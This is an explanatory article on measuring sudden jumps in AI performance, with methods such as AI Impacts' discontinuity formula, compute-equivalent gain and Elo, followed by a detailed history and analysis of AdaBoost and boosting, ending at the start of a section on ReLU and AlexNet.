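# Sudden gains in AI from single algorithmic ideas: AdaBoost, ReLU, Monte Carlo tree search in Go and deep Q-learning on Atari

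## What counts as a sudden jump in AI performance, and how is it measured?

A jump in artificial intelligence (AI) is a gain in performance, within a year or two, well above what the earlier trend predicted. Histories of the field often describe progress as a series of such jumps, in which someone publishes a new algorithm, scores on a standard test rise abruptly, and researchers then spend years refining the method through smaller improvements. Four well-known cases seem to fit this pattern.

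| Method | Date | Task | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 1995 | Sorting examples into categories | Share of new examples the program gets wrong |
| Rectified linear unit (ReLU) in deep networks | Idea 2010, leap 2012 | Naming the objects in photographs | Share of photographs mislabelled |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 2006 | Playing the board game Go | Elo rating or Go rank |
| Deep Q-learning | 2013–2015 | Playing Atari video games | Human-normalised score (random play is 0%, a reference human 100%) |

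A gain credited to a new algorithm may look abrupt on one graph and ordinary on another, and even a real jump may come more from faster computers or larger datasets than from the algorithm. Checking either point requires clear definitions and an agreed way of measuring.

### Some machine-learning basics

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In machine learning, programmers collect examples with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program to fit them, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The training error is the share of these examples that the program still gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong among other examples, kept out of training. Researchers judge a classifier by its test error, because a program that has memorised its training examples can have a training error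 of zero and be useless on anything new.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a neural network as interconnected nodes arranged in layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, such as ReLU, to the sum. The output goes to the next layer, and a "deep" network has many layers. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which the computer calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this many times. Convolutional networks, a variant suited to images, apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so they can detect a pattern wherever it appears.

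Games need a different approach, because nobody supplies the right answer for each move. In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. Programs for chess and Go have traditionally relied on game-tree search, which looks ahead through the possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. The tree branches too quickly for any computer to search all of it, so a good program needs a way to choose which branches to explore and a way to judge the positions where the search stops.

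Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed task with a score. To find out how much one part of a system contributes to its score, they run an ablation, in which they remove or replace that part and measure again. Gains measured separately in this way can add up to more than the total gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a decade of improvements to language models. They multiplied the separate savings in computation and predicted that the combined package would be 21.7 times as efficient as the old design, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

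### Years of progress at the old rate

The most explicit method for measuring the size of a jump comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. The investigation examined ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies to see how often progress had been abrupt. It measured each jump by how many years early the new result arrived.

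The researchers begin with a metric and a dated series of its record values. For each new record they decide what trend the previous ones followed, normally a straight line or an exponential curve, and over which stretch of years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* specifies that the past rate is the average between the first and last points of that stretch, with no fitted line. They then work out how many years at that rate would have produced the new gain, and subtract the years that really passed:

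$$D = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Here $x$ is the metric, $t$ the date and $r$ the past rate per year. For an exponential trend, the same formula works on the logarithm of the metric. In AI Impacts' example, the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend had been two units a year. A new development now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the past rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

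Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once has a discontinuity of zero. This choice is defensible, but it means the method detects only progress ahead of the earlier trend and misses sudden jumps that just catch up to it.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and one of at least 100 years "large". It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. A point far from the trend is less surprising if the earlier data are sparse or jagged. Researchers assess robustness by judgement, not by a formula.

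The thresholds suit records that go back centuries but work poorly for AI, where a benchmark may have only a few years of history when a notable result appears. A method that delivers five years of progress in one year is a jump by ordinary standards, yet it falls short of the ten years required for "moderate". For the four cases, the size of the jump in years is more informative than whether it reaches ten.

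### Compute-equivalent gain

Years are an awkward unit when the trend itself is in doubt. An alternative is to ask how much extra compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, would have bought the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed this as a common currency for improvements whose benefits show up on different benchmarks. The calculation goes as follows:

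1. Train a model with compute $C$ and without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the improvement, at the same $C$.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the improvement would need to match it.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this number, because five times the compute tends to make a model better at nearly everything, while teaching it to use a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else. They also worked from other people's published results, so many of their figures are only lower bounds.

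The gain from an algorithmic idea may also depend on how much compute is used. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence while carrying a memory forward. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of 2017, they put the ratio at about 77. The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent innovation, meaning its benefit grows with the amount of compute. A compute-equivalent gain for such a method means little unless the scale is also given, so they treat the gain as a function of compute.

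These gains can be roughly converted back into years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, a 5-fold gain equals a little over one year of compute growth ($\ln 5/\ln 4.1 \approx 1.1$), and a 77-fold gain equals about three. These figures cover only growth in hardware and spending. The field also progresses through other algorithmic improvements, so the same gain would equal fewer years of overall progress.

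### Elo ratings

A Go program has no error rate. It wins or loses, and how often depends on the opponent. The Elo system, which comes from chess, deals with this by giving every player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts the result. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which player $i$ has rating $R_i$ and player $j$ has rating $R_j$:

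$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

$E_i$ is the expected score of player $i$, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −0.5, and the expected score is $1/(1 + 0.316)$, or 0.76. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, lists the same value in its official conversion table for differences of 198 to 206 points.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out that adding a constant to every rating would not change any prediction. The rating system also assumes that strength is transitive, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Programs with peculiar weaknesses can violate this assumption.

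Elo is convenient for measuring jumps because a 200-point gap means the same odds at the bottom of the scale as at the top. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts investigation, found a long-run trend of around 50 points a year for chess programs. At that rate, a 200-point gain in a single year is four years of progress, which makes it a three-year discontinuity. She also collected experiments in which doubling a Go program's computation added roughly 100 points, with smaller gains at higher levels. A better algorithm worth 200 points in that range would therefore match two doublings of the compute used to play, a compute-equivalent gain of about four.

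Ratings can still mislead readers about what caused a jump. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, Grace found that all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one leap at the end of 2008. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, had taken the lead, but the association had also moved some programs to much faster machines at the same time, and the average program gained 120 points. Two other lists that kept the same hardware also rose around then, so the new program probably caused part of the leap. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the whole leap at four years of progress, without separating the effect of the software from that of the hardware.

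### How the choice of scale makes or removes a jump

Suppose the best error rate on a benchmark over five successive years is 48, 30, 18, 17 and 16 per cent, and in the sixth year a new method lowers it to 8 per cent. Is that a jump? The table below gives the size of the discontinuity in years, calculated with AI Impacts' formula for three ways of expressing the error and two baseline periods.

| Scale | Trend from years 1–5 | Trend from years 3–5 |
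|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 7 |
| Logarithm of error | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| 1 / error | 5 | 17 |

In the top row, the error fell by 32 points over the whole four-year period, or 8 points a year, so a further fall of 8 points in one year is exactly on trend. Between years 3 and 5, however, the error fell by only one point a year, and at that rate the new method made eight years of progress in one. Further down the table, the logarithm counts every halving of the error equally, whether from 48 to 24 or from 16 to 8, and the inverse gives even more weight to gains near zero. Depending on the scale and the period used for the trend, the same six numbers can be read as anything from no jump to a 17-year discontinuity.

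Raw error is a poor candidate for a straight-line trend, because cutting it from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* prefers the logarithm or the inverse for this reason. AlexNet was the convolutional network that won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It was 3 years ahead of the trend on raw error, 4 on the logarithm and 6 on the inverse, but the baseline was two years of competition, too short to reveal the shape of any trend. No scale is neutral, though. Grace observes that progress slowing by one measure is always speeding up by some other, and it is sensible to pick a measure close to what one cares about, if possible before looking at the result.

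The measured size of a jump depends as much on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that warship sizes had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a finite date. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

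All-or-nothing scoring can also make gradual improvement look sudden. If a task has ten steps and only a flawless answer counts, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% lifts the score from 11% to 60%, assuming the steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose argument *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, think this effect explains many apparent leaps in language models. It may not explain all of them, because *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two multiple-choice tests still began to rise sharply at a certain point when scored on continuous scales.

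### The date of an idea and the date of its effect

The causes of a sudden jump can predate it by years, as they did in aviation. Powered aeroplanes first flew in 1903, at about the speed of a fast ocean liner, and got faster from then on. This didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because no plane could fly that far without stopping. When one finally did in 1919, it was around four times as fast as the best liner. Grace attributes the discontinuity to years of gradual improvement in speed, which affected the record only once planes had enough range to make the crossing.

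An algorithm can have a threshold of this kind in compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) describes a class of advances that help little, or even hurt performance, at the compute available when they appear, but bring large gains with more. A researcher who tested such an idea early would reasonably have dropped it. The jump would then come when large enough computers became affordable, possibly long after the idea first appeared.

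A benchmark can also add a delay. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, so any earlier advance in image recognition could appear in its results only as part of the starting level.

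## How does AdaBoost work, and how much did it gain over earlier methods?

AdaBoost combines many inaccurate classifiers into one accurate classifier. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning method that does only slightly better than guessing can always be used to build one that is almost never wrong. AdaBoost came out of this theoretical question.

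In *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) illustrate boosting with the example of a gambler who wants a program to pick winning horses. An expert gambler can't explain his own betting strategy, but he can offer a rule of thumb when shown the results of a few races, such as backing the horse with the best odds. One such rule is barely better than chance, but the gambler can get more by showing the expert other races. He has to decide which races to show and how to combine the rules. Boosting is the general name for methods that make both decisions.

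### Weak and strong learners

In the formal version, a learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. A strong learner can reach any chosen error rate above zero, with any chosen probability below one, in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. A weak learner only has to reach an error of $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, where the small positive number $\gamma$ is its advantage over a coin toss. Both have to succeed whatever the distribution is. Boosting depends on that condition because it changes the distribution and calls the weak learner again.

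It was quite possible that the answer would be no. Kearns and Valiant had shown that if all inputs are equally likely, a weak learner exists for the monotone Boolean functions (true-or-false formulas in which switching an input to "true" never switches the output to "false") but a strong learner does not. Robert Schapire nevertheless proved in 1990 that weak and strong learning are equivalent when the learner has to cope with every distribution. His construction calls the weak learner three times:

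1. Train a classifier on ordinary examples.
2. Train another on a selection of examples that the first classifier gets right exactly half the time, so that its answers are no help.
3. Train a third only on examples where the other two disagree.
4. Let the three vote.

If each of the three classifiers has an error of at most $p$ on its own examples, their vote has an error of at most $3p^2 - 2p^3$. With $p = 0.4$ this is 0.352, a small improvement. But the three can then be treated as a single, slightly better learner, and three such groups can vote together. After five levels of voting the error is below 3%, though this takes $3^5 = 243$ classifiers.

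Yoav Freund then replaced the nested votes with one large majority vote. The abstract of *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* states that the method combines the smallest possible number of classifiers. A serious drawback in practice was that the user had to supply $\gamma$, the learning program's worst-case advantage, beforehand. Users normally don't know this value, and the real advantage changes from one distribution to the next. The method also gained nothing when a classifier turned out much better than the assumed minimum.

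### The algorithm

Freund and Schapire (1995) removed this requirement with AdaBoost, which they presented at a conference in March 1995. AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting", measures each classifier's error as it runs and sets its parameters accordingly.

In the usual modern notation there are $N$ training examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Every example starts with the weight $D_1(i) = 1/N$. In each round $t$, from 1 to $T$, the program does the following:

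1. Train a classifier $h_t$ on the weighted examples.
2. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. This sum is its error $\varepsilon_t$.
3. Give the classifier a vote of $\alpha_t = \tfrac12 \ln\dfrac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$.
4. Multiply the weight of each wrongly classified example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and of each correctly classified one by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then divide all the weights by their total so that they again add up to 1.

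For a new example, the program adds up $\alpha_t h_t(x)$ over all rounds and outputs $+1$ or $-1$, matching the sign of the sum. A classifier with a 50% error rate gets a vote $\alpha_t$ of 0, and one with a 10% error rate gets about 1.1. The 1997 article uses labels of 0 and 1 and votes twice as large, which doesn't change the predictions.

If a classifier gets three of ten training points wrong, and each point starts with a weight of 0.100, its error is 0.3 and its vote has a weight of $\tfrac12\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42$. Reweighting then raises each of the three misclassified points to 0.167 and lowers each of the other seven to 0.071, so the three together carry exactly half the total weight. Freund and Schapire point out in a footnote that this happens in every round, which makes the last classifier no better than a coin toss on the new weights. To be useful, the next classifier must therefore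 capture information that the last one missed.

Now suppose the second rule gets three different points wrong, and the third rule another three. Their weighted errors are 0.214 and 0.136, and their votes are 0.65 and 0.92. At most one rule gets any point wrong, and the other two always outvote it, so the combined classifier gets all ten points right even though each rule got three wrong.

The same quantities give a guarantee for the training error:

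$$\text{training error} \le \prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$$

The proof uses the weighted sum of votes, $F(x)$. If the final answer on example $i$ is wrong, $y_iF(x_i)$ is zero or negative, so $e^{-y_iF(x_i)}$ is at least 1. The average of this exponential over the training set is therefore at least the training error. This average also equals the product of the totals by which the program divided the weights in step 4. Each total is $(1-\varepsilon_t)e^{-\alpha_t} + \varepsilon_t e^{\alpha_t}$, which is smallest when $\alpha_t$ is the vote in step 3. With that vote, the total equals $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$.

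Each factor is below 1 unless the error is exactly one half. If every classifier beats a coin toss by at least $\gamma$, the product is at most $e^{-2\gamma^2T}$. When $\gamma$ is ten percentage points, this bound falls to 1% after 231 rounds. After 346 rounds it is below 0.1%, so a training set of 1,000 examples has no errors left. The bound is loose, though, and in the example with ten data points it still allows an error of 52% after three rounds, when the actual error is zero.

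AdaBoost grew out of Freund and Schapire's work on a gambler who divides his stake among several friends and, race by race, shifts money towards those who do well. In boosting, the training examples replace the friends and the classifiers replace the races, and an example's weight grows when the classifier does badly on it. Applying the gambling method directly would have required knowing $\gamma$, the classifiers' minimum edge over random guessing, and four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

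### The first experiments

The theory covers training error, but users care about test error. Freund and Schapire (1996) tested AdaBoost on 27 datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, in *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to recognising printed letters, and the training sets had between 47 and 16,000 examples. Where a dataset had no separate test set, they divided it into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, rotating until each part had served as the test set. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

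They compared boosting with bagging, a simpler method by the statistician Leo Breiman. Bagging trains each classifier on a random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, and gives every classifier an equal vote. *Bagging and boosting variants for handling classifications problems* explains that much of bagging's benefit comes from the vote, which helps cancel out random variation between the classifiers. Both methods combine many classifiers, but only boosting concentrates on the examples that earlier classifiers got wrong, so comparing them isolates the effect of this reweighting.

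Each method ran for 100 rounds with each of three learners. The simplest looked for the best test on a single attribute, such as "is the patient over 50?". The second built a rule from several such tests joined by "and". The third was C4.5, a widely used program by Ross Quinlan that builds decision trees, in which each answer determines the next question. The table shows the average reduction in test error compared with using the learner alone. For bagging with the first two learners, it shows the result for the better of two variants.

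| Learner | Reduction from boosting | Reduction from bagging |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute test | 55.2% | 11.0% |
| Rule with several tests | 53.0% | 18.8% |
| C4.5 decision tree | 24.8% | 20.0% |

Boosting did far better than bagging with the two simple learners. On a set of chess endgames, a single-attribute test had an error rate of 32.8%, which bagging reduced to 30.7% and boosting to 4.4%. A hundred such tests combined by boosting were about as accurate as a full C4.5 decision tree. Their error rate was at least two percentage points lower on ten datasets, at least two points higher on three, and within two points on the other 14.

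The difference between boosting and bagging was much smaller with C4.5 decision trees. Boosting's error was more than two percentage points lower than bagging's on six datasets, and never more than two points higher. In one of boosting's best results, on the 16,000 printed letters, a single tree had an error of 13.8%, bagged trees 6.8% and boosted trees 3.3%. But on one set of congressional voting records, boosting raised the error from 3.5% to 5.1%.

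Some of these results required a change to the algorithm. The basic version of AdaBoost stops when a classifier's error is above 50%. With 26 letters to choose from, a simple rule can have an error above 50% and still be much better than a random guess, which is wrong 96% of the time. Freund and Schapire therefore let each classifier name several plausible labels, and scored it by how well it separated the right label from the wrong ones. On a satellite-image task with six categories, the basic version left the error of single-attribute tests unchanged at 58.3%, while the modified version reduced it to 14.9%.

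In the same year, Quinlan tested both methods on his own program, C4.5, in *Bagging, Boosting, and C4.5*. He used far fewer rounds and passed the weights directly to C4.5, whereas Freund and Schapire had used them to draw a random sample for each tree. Boosting beat bagging by more than it had in their experiments. Quinlan thought their sampling might explain the difference, because it leaves some examples out of each tree and so loses an advantage that boosting has over bagging. He also found boosting less reliable, with a higher error than a single tree on six datasets.

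Later comparisons found a reason for the pattern in the table. A classifier can be wrong because its form is too simple for the problem (bias) or because it depends too much on the particular examples it was trained on (variance). Bagging mainly reduces variance. Boosting reduces both when the learner is unstable, as decision trees are. A single-attribute test has high bias, so boosting can remove a lot of its error. Boosting increased the variance of naive Bayes, a very stable method that treats the attributes as independent evidence.

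### Was it a jump?

AI Impacts' formula requires a dated series of earlier records, but these experiments only compare methods at one moment. We can still express the gain in years if we assume a rate for the earlier trend, as the table below does on a logarithmic scale for the averages with C4.5. The figures are rough because an average of percentage reductions is not the same as a reduction in one error rate.

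| Assumed earlier fall in error, per year | Boosting compared with a single tree | Boosting compared with bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 years | 3 years |
| 5% | 5.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 2.7 years | 0.6 years |

C4.5 dates from 1993, so the discontinuity is the figure in the middle column minus about three years. At 2% a year the jump is 11 years, which AI Impacts would call moderate, and at 10% there is no jump. Whatever the rate, most of the abrupt mid-1990s gain over a single decision tree came from letting many trees vote, as bagging does. Bagging appeared at almost the same time as AdaBoost, which added a smaller gain. For very simple rules, the gain came from AdaBoost itself, but it only brought a poor method level with a good one.

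Compute-equivalent gain can't be used to compare boosting with a single tree. C4.5 builds one tree and stops, and running it a hundred times on the same data gives the same tree each time, so no amount of extra compute would match the boosted result. The comparison with bagging is fair on compute, since both methods train 100 trees. Quinlan considered the extra computation well worthwhile in many applications, and observed that rapidly improving computers had already made researchers less concerned about running time.

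Breiman's *Arcing classifiers* reports an experiment that comes close to an ablation of AdaBoost. He kept the idea of giving more weight to difficult examples but replaced the formulas. His version, arc-x4, weights each example in proportion to $1 + m^4$, where $m$ is the number of earlier classifiers that got it wrong, and gives every classifier an equal vote. On ten real datasets, arc-x4 and AdaBoost performed equally well. Breiman concluded that the benefit comes from adapting the sample to earlier mistakes and has little to do with AdaBoost's particular form. Schapire's 1990 proof already contained this adaptive element, and he had tested it on handwriting with Harris Drucker and Patrice Simard before AdaBoost existed. AdaBoost added a version that anyone could run without knowing $\gamma$.

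### Why the test error kept falling

A classifier made of 100 trees is much more complicated than one tree, so learning theory gave reason to expect it to fit accidents in the training data. In 1997, Freund and Schapire themselves recommended limiting the number of rounds. Their analysis used the VC-dimension, which measures the complexity of a family of classifiers by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. If the weak classifiers have a VC-dimension of 2, the formula gives an upper limit of about 4,900 for the VC-dimension of the combined classifier after 100 rounds. Even with 16,000 training examples, the resulting limit on the gap between training and test error is above 100%, which any classifier would meet.

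The experiments went the other way. Freund and Schapire boosted a classifier for handwritten digits that compares each new image with a small set of stored examples. These are the error rates, in per cent, when they divided the data at random:

| Round | Bound on training error | Training error | Test error | Test error, same number of stored images, no boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 6.2 |
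| 10 | 16.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 13 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Training error reached zero by round 13, but test error then fell by almost another third. Boosting may not be the cause, because each round also added stored images, and a method without boosting improved nearly as much from having more of them (last column). Quinlan provides better evidence that boosting can still help after training error reaches zero. He stopped boosting as soon as the combined classifier got every training example right, which often took only three trees, and the results were worse on most datasets than when he let it continue.

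AdaBoost's inventors and two colleagues proposed an explanation in 1997. The training error records only whether the vote on an example came out right, and ignores how close it was. They defined the margin of an example as the weighted votes for the right answer minus those for the wrong answer, divided by the total:

$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{y\sum_t \alpha_t h_t(x)}{\sum_t \alpha_t}$$

A margin of 1 means a unanimous correct vote, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. In the example with ten points, the combined classifier made no errors, but the three points that the third rule got wrong had a margin of only 0.08. A slight change in the votes would have tipped them over. Further rounds put more weight on such points and increase their margins. For any threshold $\theta$, the share of training examples with a margin of $\theta$ or less is at most

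$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t^{\,1-\theta}(1-\varepsilon_t)^{1+\theta}}$$

which is the earlier bound again when $\theta = 0$. As long as the classifiers keep a sufficient advantage, this share shrinks exponentially too. The researchers then proved that the test error is at most the share of training examples with margins below $\theta$, plus a term that depends on the complexity of one weak classifier, the number of examples and $\theta$. The number of rounds does not appear in it. On the printed letters, boosted C4.5 had no training errors after five rounds and a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds the test error was 3.1%, and the smallest margin had risen from 0.14 to 0.55.

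Breiman tested this account directly. If larger margins cause lower test error, an algorithm that produces larger margins than AdaBoost should have lower test error too. He designed one, arc-gv, which provably maximises the smallest margin. Using trees with the same number of leaves, arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost, but its test error was usually higher. For several years this result seemed to refute the account.

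In 2006 Lev Reyzin and Schapire repeated Breiman's experiment and found that arc-gv's trees were deeper than AdaBoost's, even though they had as many leaves. The bound depends on the complexity of the individual trees as well as on the margins, so Breiman had not isolated the effect of the margins. When Reyzin and Schapire used single-split trees, whose complexity can't vary, arc-gv still had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins for most examples. Wei Gao and Zhi-Hua Zhou later proved a sharper bound based on the whole distribution of margins. The margin account survived in this modified form and explains why extra rounds need not do harm, but its bounds are still too loose to predict test error or to guide a choice between two boosting methods.

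### Mislabelled data

Concentrating on difficult examples is a mistake if they are difficult because they are mislabelled. Suppose one of ten equally weighted training points has the wrong label, and three successive rules, each with an error of 0.3, put it in its true class. Each time this counts as an error, so the point's weight rises from 0.100 to 0.167, then 0.278, then 0.463. The next rule will probably fit the wrong label, because otherwise this one point would add nearly half the total weight to its error. When Freund and Schapire looked at the digits with the largest weights, they found some that were mislabelled or very untypical.

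Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels confirmed that wrong labels harm boosting. When the labels were clean or nearly so, boosted C4.5 trees were more accurate than bagged trees or trees with randomly chosen splits. With a substantial share of wrong labels, bagging was much better than boosting. Bagging samples the training examples at random, so it doesn't systematically raise the weight of a mislabeled example, and many of its samples omit that example.

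Boosting sometimes failed after only a few rounds, too early for the combined classifier to have become very complicated, so Quinlan suspected that unbalanced weights were also a cause. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the three species started with equal weight, but within a few rounds the weights became badly unbalanced between species. A tree trained on such weights is likely to favour one species, and it may still receive a large vote.

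Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved in 2010 that the problem with wrong labels goes beyond AdaBoost. Their result covers every booster that works by minimising a convex function of the margins (one whose graph curves upwards), which includes most of the well-known ones. The proof needs only four training points and two rules, each of which gives a point a numerical score. All four points belong to the positive class, and $s$ is a very small number:

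| Points | Score from rule A | Score from rule B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 |
| One | $s$ | $5s$ |
| Two | $s$ | $-s$ |

Rule A alone is right about all four. If the same small share of labels is flipped at every point, the booster keeps rule A's vote small, because rule A's score on the point in the top row is so large that a large vote would produce an extremely high loss on that point's flipped copies. Nothing similar limits rule B's vote. Rule B gains more from the point with $5s$ than it loses on the two with $-s$, so its vote grows until it outweighs rule A on those two. The final classifier is therefore wrong on half of the data, which is no better than random guessing.

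The theorem describes a worst case built around a particular pair of rules. A decision tree with two splits could separate the three locations and predict the majority label at each, which would be correct everywhere. In practice, people limit the damage by stopping early, shrinking each round's contribution, or choosing a loss function that penalises large errors less severely. The last option became available after statisticians worked out what AdaBoost was minimising.

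### From AdaBoost to gradient boosting

In 2000, Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani showed that AdaBoost builds a sum of simple functions, $F(x)$, one at a time. Each step reduces the average of $e^{-yF(x)}$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The same exponential appears in the proof of the training bound. With unlimited data, the best possible $F(x)$ is half the logarithm of the odds that the label is $+1$. AdaBoost is therefore related to logistic regression, the standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, and one could replace the exponential with a milder penalty. If $F(x)$ is wrong by 3 units, the exponential penalty is about 20, while the logistic penalty in their LogitBoost algorithm is about 6.

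The best-known application of AdaBoost came a year later. Paul Viola and Michael Jones wanted to find faces in photographs fast enough for live video. Their detector examines square windows of the image, the smallest 24 pixels wide, and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. (The eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks.) A 24-pixel window allows about 180,000 such comparisons, far too many to compute each time, so Viola and Jones used AdaBoost to select 6,061 good ones and arranged them in a cascade of 38 stages. The early stages make only a handful of comparisons and discard most windows that contain no face. Only the remaining windows go on to the later stages, which make more comparisons. On average the detector needed about ten comparisons per window.

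The detector processed 15 small images per second on an ordinary 700 MHz processor, about 15 times as fast as the best-known earlier detector, with similar accuracy. If processors were doubling in speed every 18 months, a 15-fold gain equals almost six years of hardware progress, so the detector was a jump in speed. AdaBoost wasn't responsible for all of the speedup. The cascade and the table of running totals, which let the program add up any rectangle with a few operations, were separate ideas.

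Friedman's gradient boosting, published in 2001, took the statistical reading to its conclusion and dropped the example weights altogether. The user chooses any smooth measure of error. In each round the program calculates, for every training example, in which direction and how strongly the current prediction should move to reduce that error, and trains a small tree to predict these corrections. It then adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running total:

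$$F_t(x) = F_{t-1}(x) + \nu\, h_t(x)$$

If the measure is squared error, the corrections are the remaining errors. Suppose a house sold for 300,000 dollars and the current prediction is 250,000, so the new tree should predict a correction of 50,000. If it predicts 40,000 and the fraction $\nu$ is 0.1, the prediction moves to 254,000. Small steps need more trees but usually give a lower test error. The method can also predict quantities such as prices, whereas basic AdaBoost only chooses between categories.

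The later refinements were partly statistical and partly matters of engineering:

- **XGBoost**, by Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin (2016), uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope to set the value of each leaf, and penalises trees with many leaves or extreme values. It ran more than ten times as fast as existing programs on one machine. Of 29 winning entries that the data-science competition site Kaggle described in 2015, 17 used it.
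- **LightGBM**, from Microsoft (2017), groups numerical values into bins and spends most of its effort on the examples with large remaining errors. Its developers reported training up to 20 times as fast as conventional gradient boosting at almost the same accuracy.
- **CatBoost**, from the Russian company Yandex (2018), deals with a subtle leak of information. If a program replaces a category such as a postcode with the average outcome for that postcode, each example's own outcome becomes part of its input. CatBoost puts the examples in a random order and calculates each average only from earlier ones.

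None of these steps was comparable to going from one tree to a hundred. Much of the gain was in speed, which let people use boosting on larger datasets and try more settings.

### Boosted trees in 2025 and after

Neural networks replaced older methods for images and text during the 2010s, but boosted trees remained strong on tabular data, which has rows for cases and columns for attributes. In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared neural networks with tree-based models on 45 medium-sized datasets. The tree-based models still performed better, even after considerable tuning of both.

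The most serious challenge has come from TabPFN, a neural network by Frank Hutter's group at the University of Freiburg. The group trained it on more than a hundred million artificial datasets to learn the general task of predicting a missing column from the others. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it returns predictions in a single pass, with no further training. The version published in *Nature* in January 2025 was for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On tables within those limits, it took a few seconds to outperform boosted trees that had been tuned for hours.

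Results were more mixed on TabArena, a continuously updated benchmark that started in 2025 with 51 datasets selected from more than a thousand. Boosted trees were still strong contenders, but ordinary neural networks had caught up with them when given enough tuning time and when several tuned versions were combined. TabPFN and similar pretrained models did best on the smaller datasets. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles tables of up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. It beat tuned boosted trees on TabArena, ending their long lead on small and medium-sized tables. Thirty years after the first AdaBoost paper, boosted trees remained a sensible choice for much larger tables and for users who need fast predictions on ordinary processors.

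## How much of the 2012 leap in image recognition came from ReLU?

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The contest had a thousand categories, and an answer counted as an error only if the correct label was missing from a program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the network from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn every negative number into zero, and ranked them as the most important feature of its architecture. They also had 1.2 million labelled photographs, two fast graphics processors (GPUs) and several ways to stop the network from memorising its examples. How much of the improvement came from ReLU depends on how well everything else would have worked without it.

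### Three activation functions

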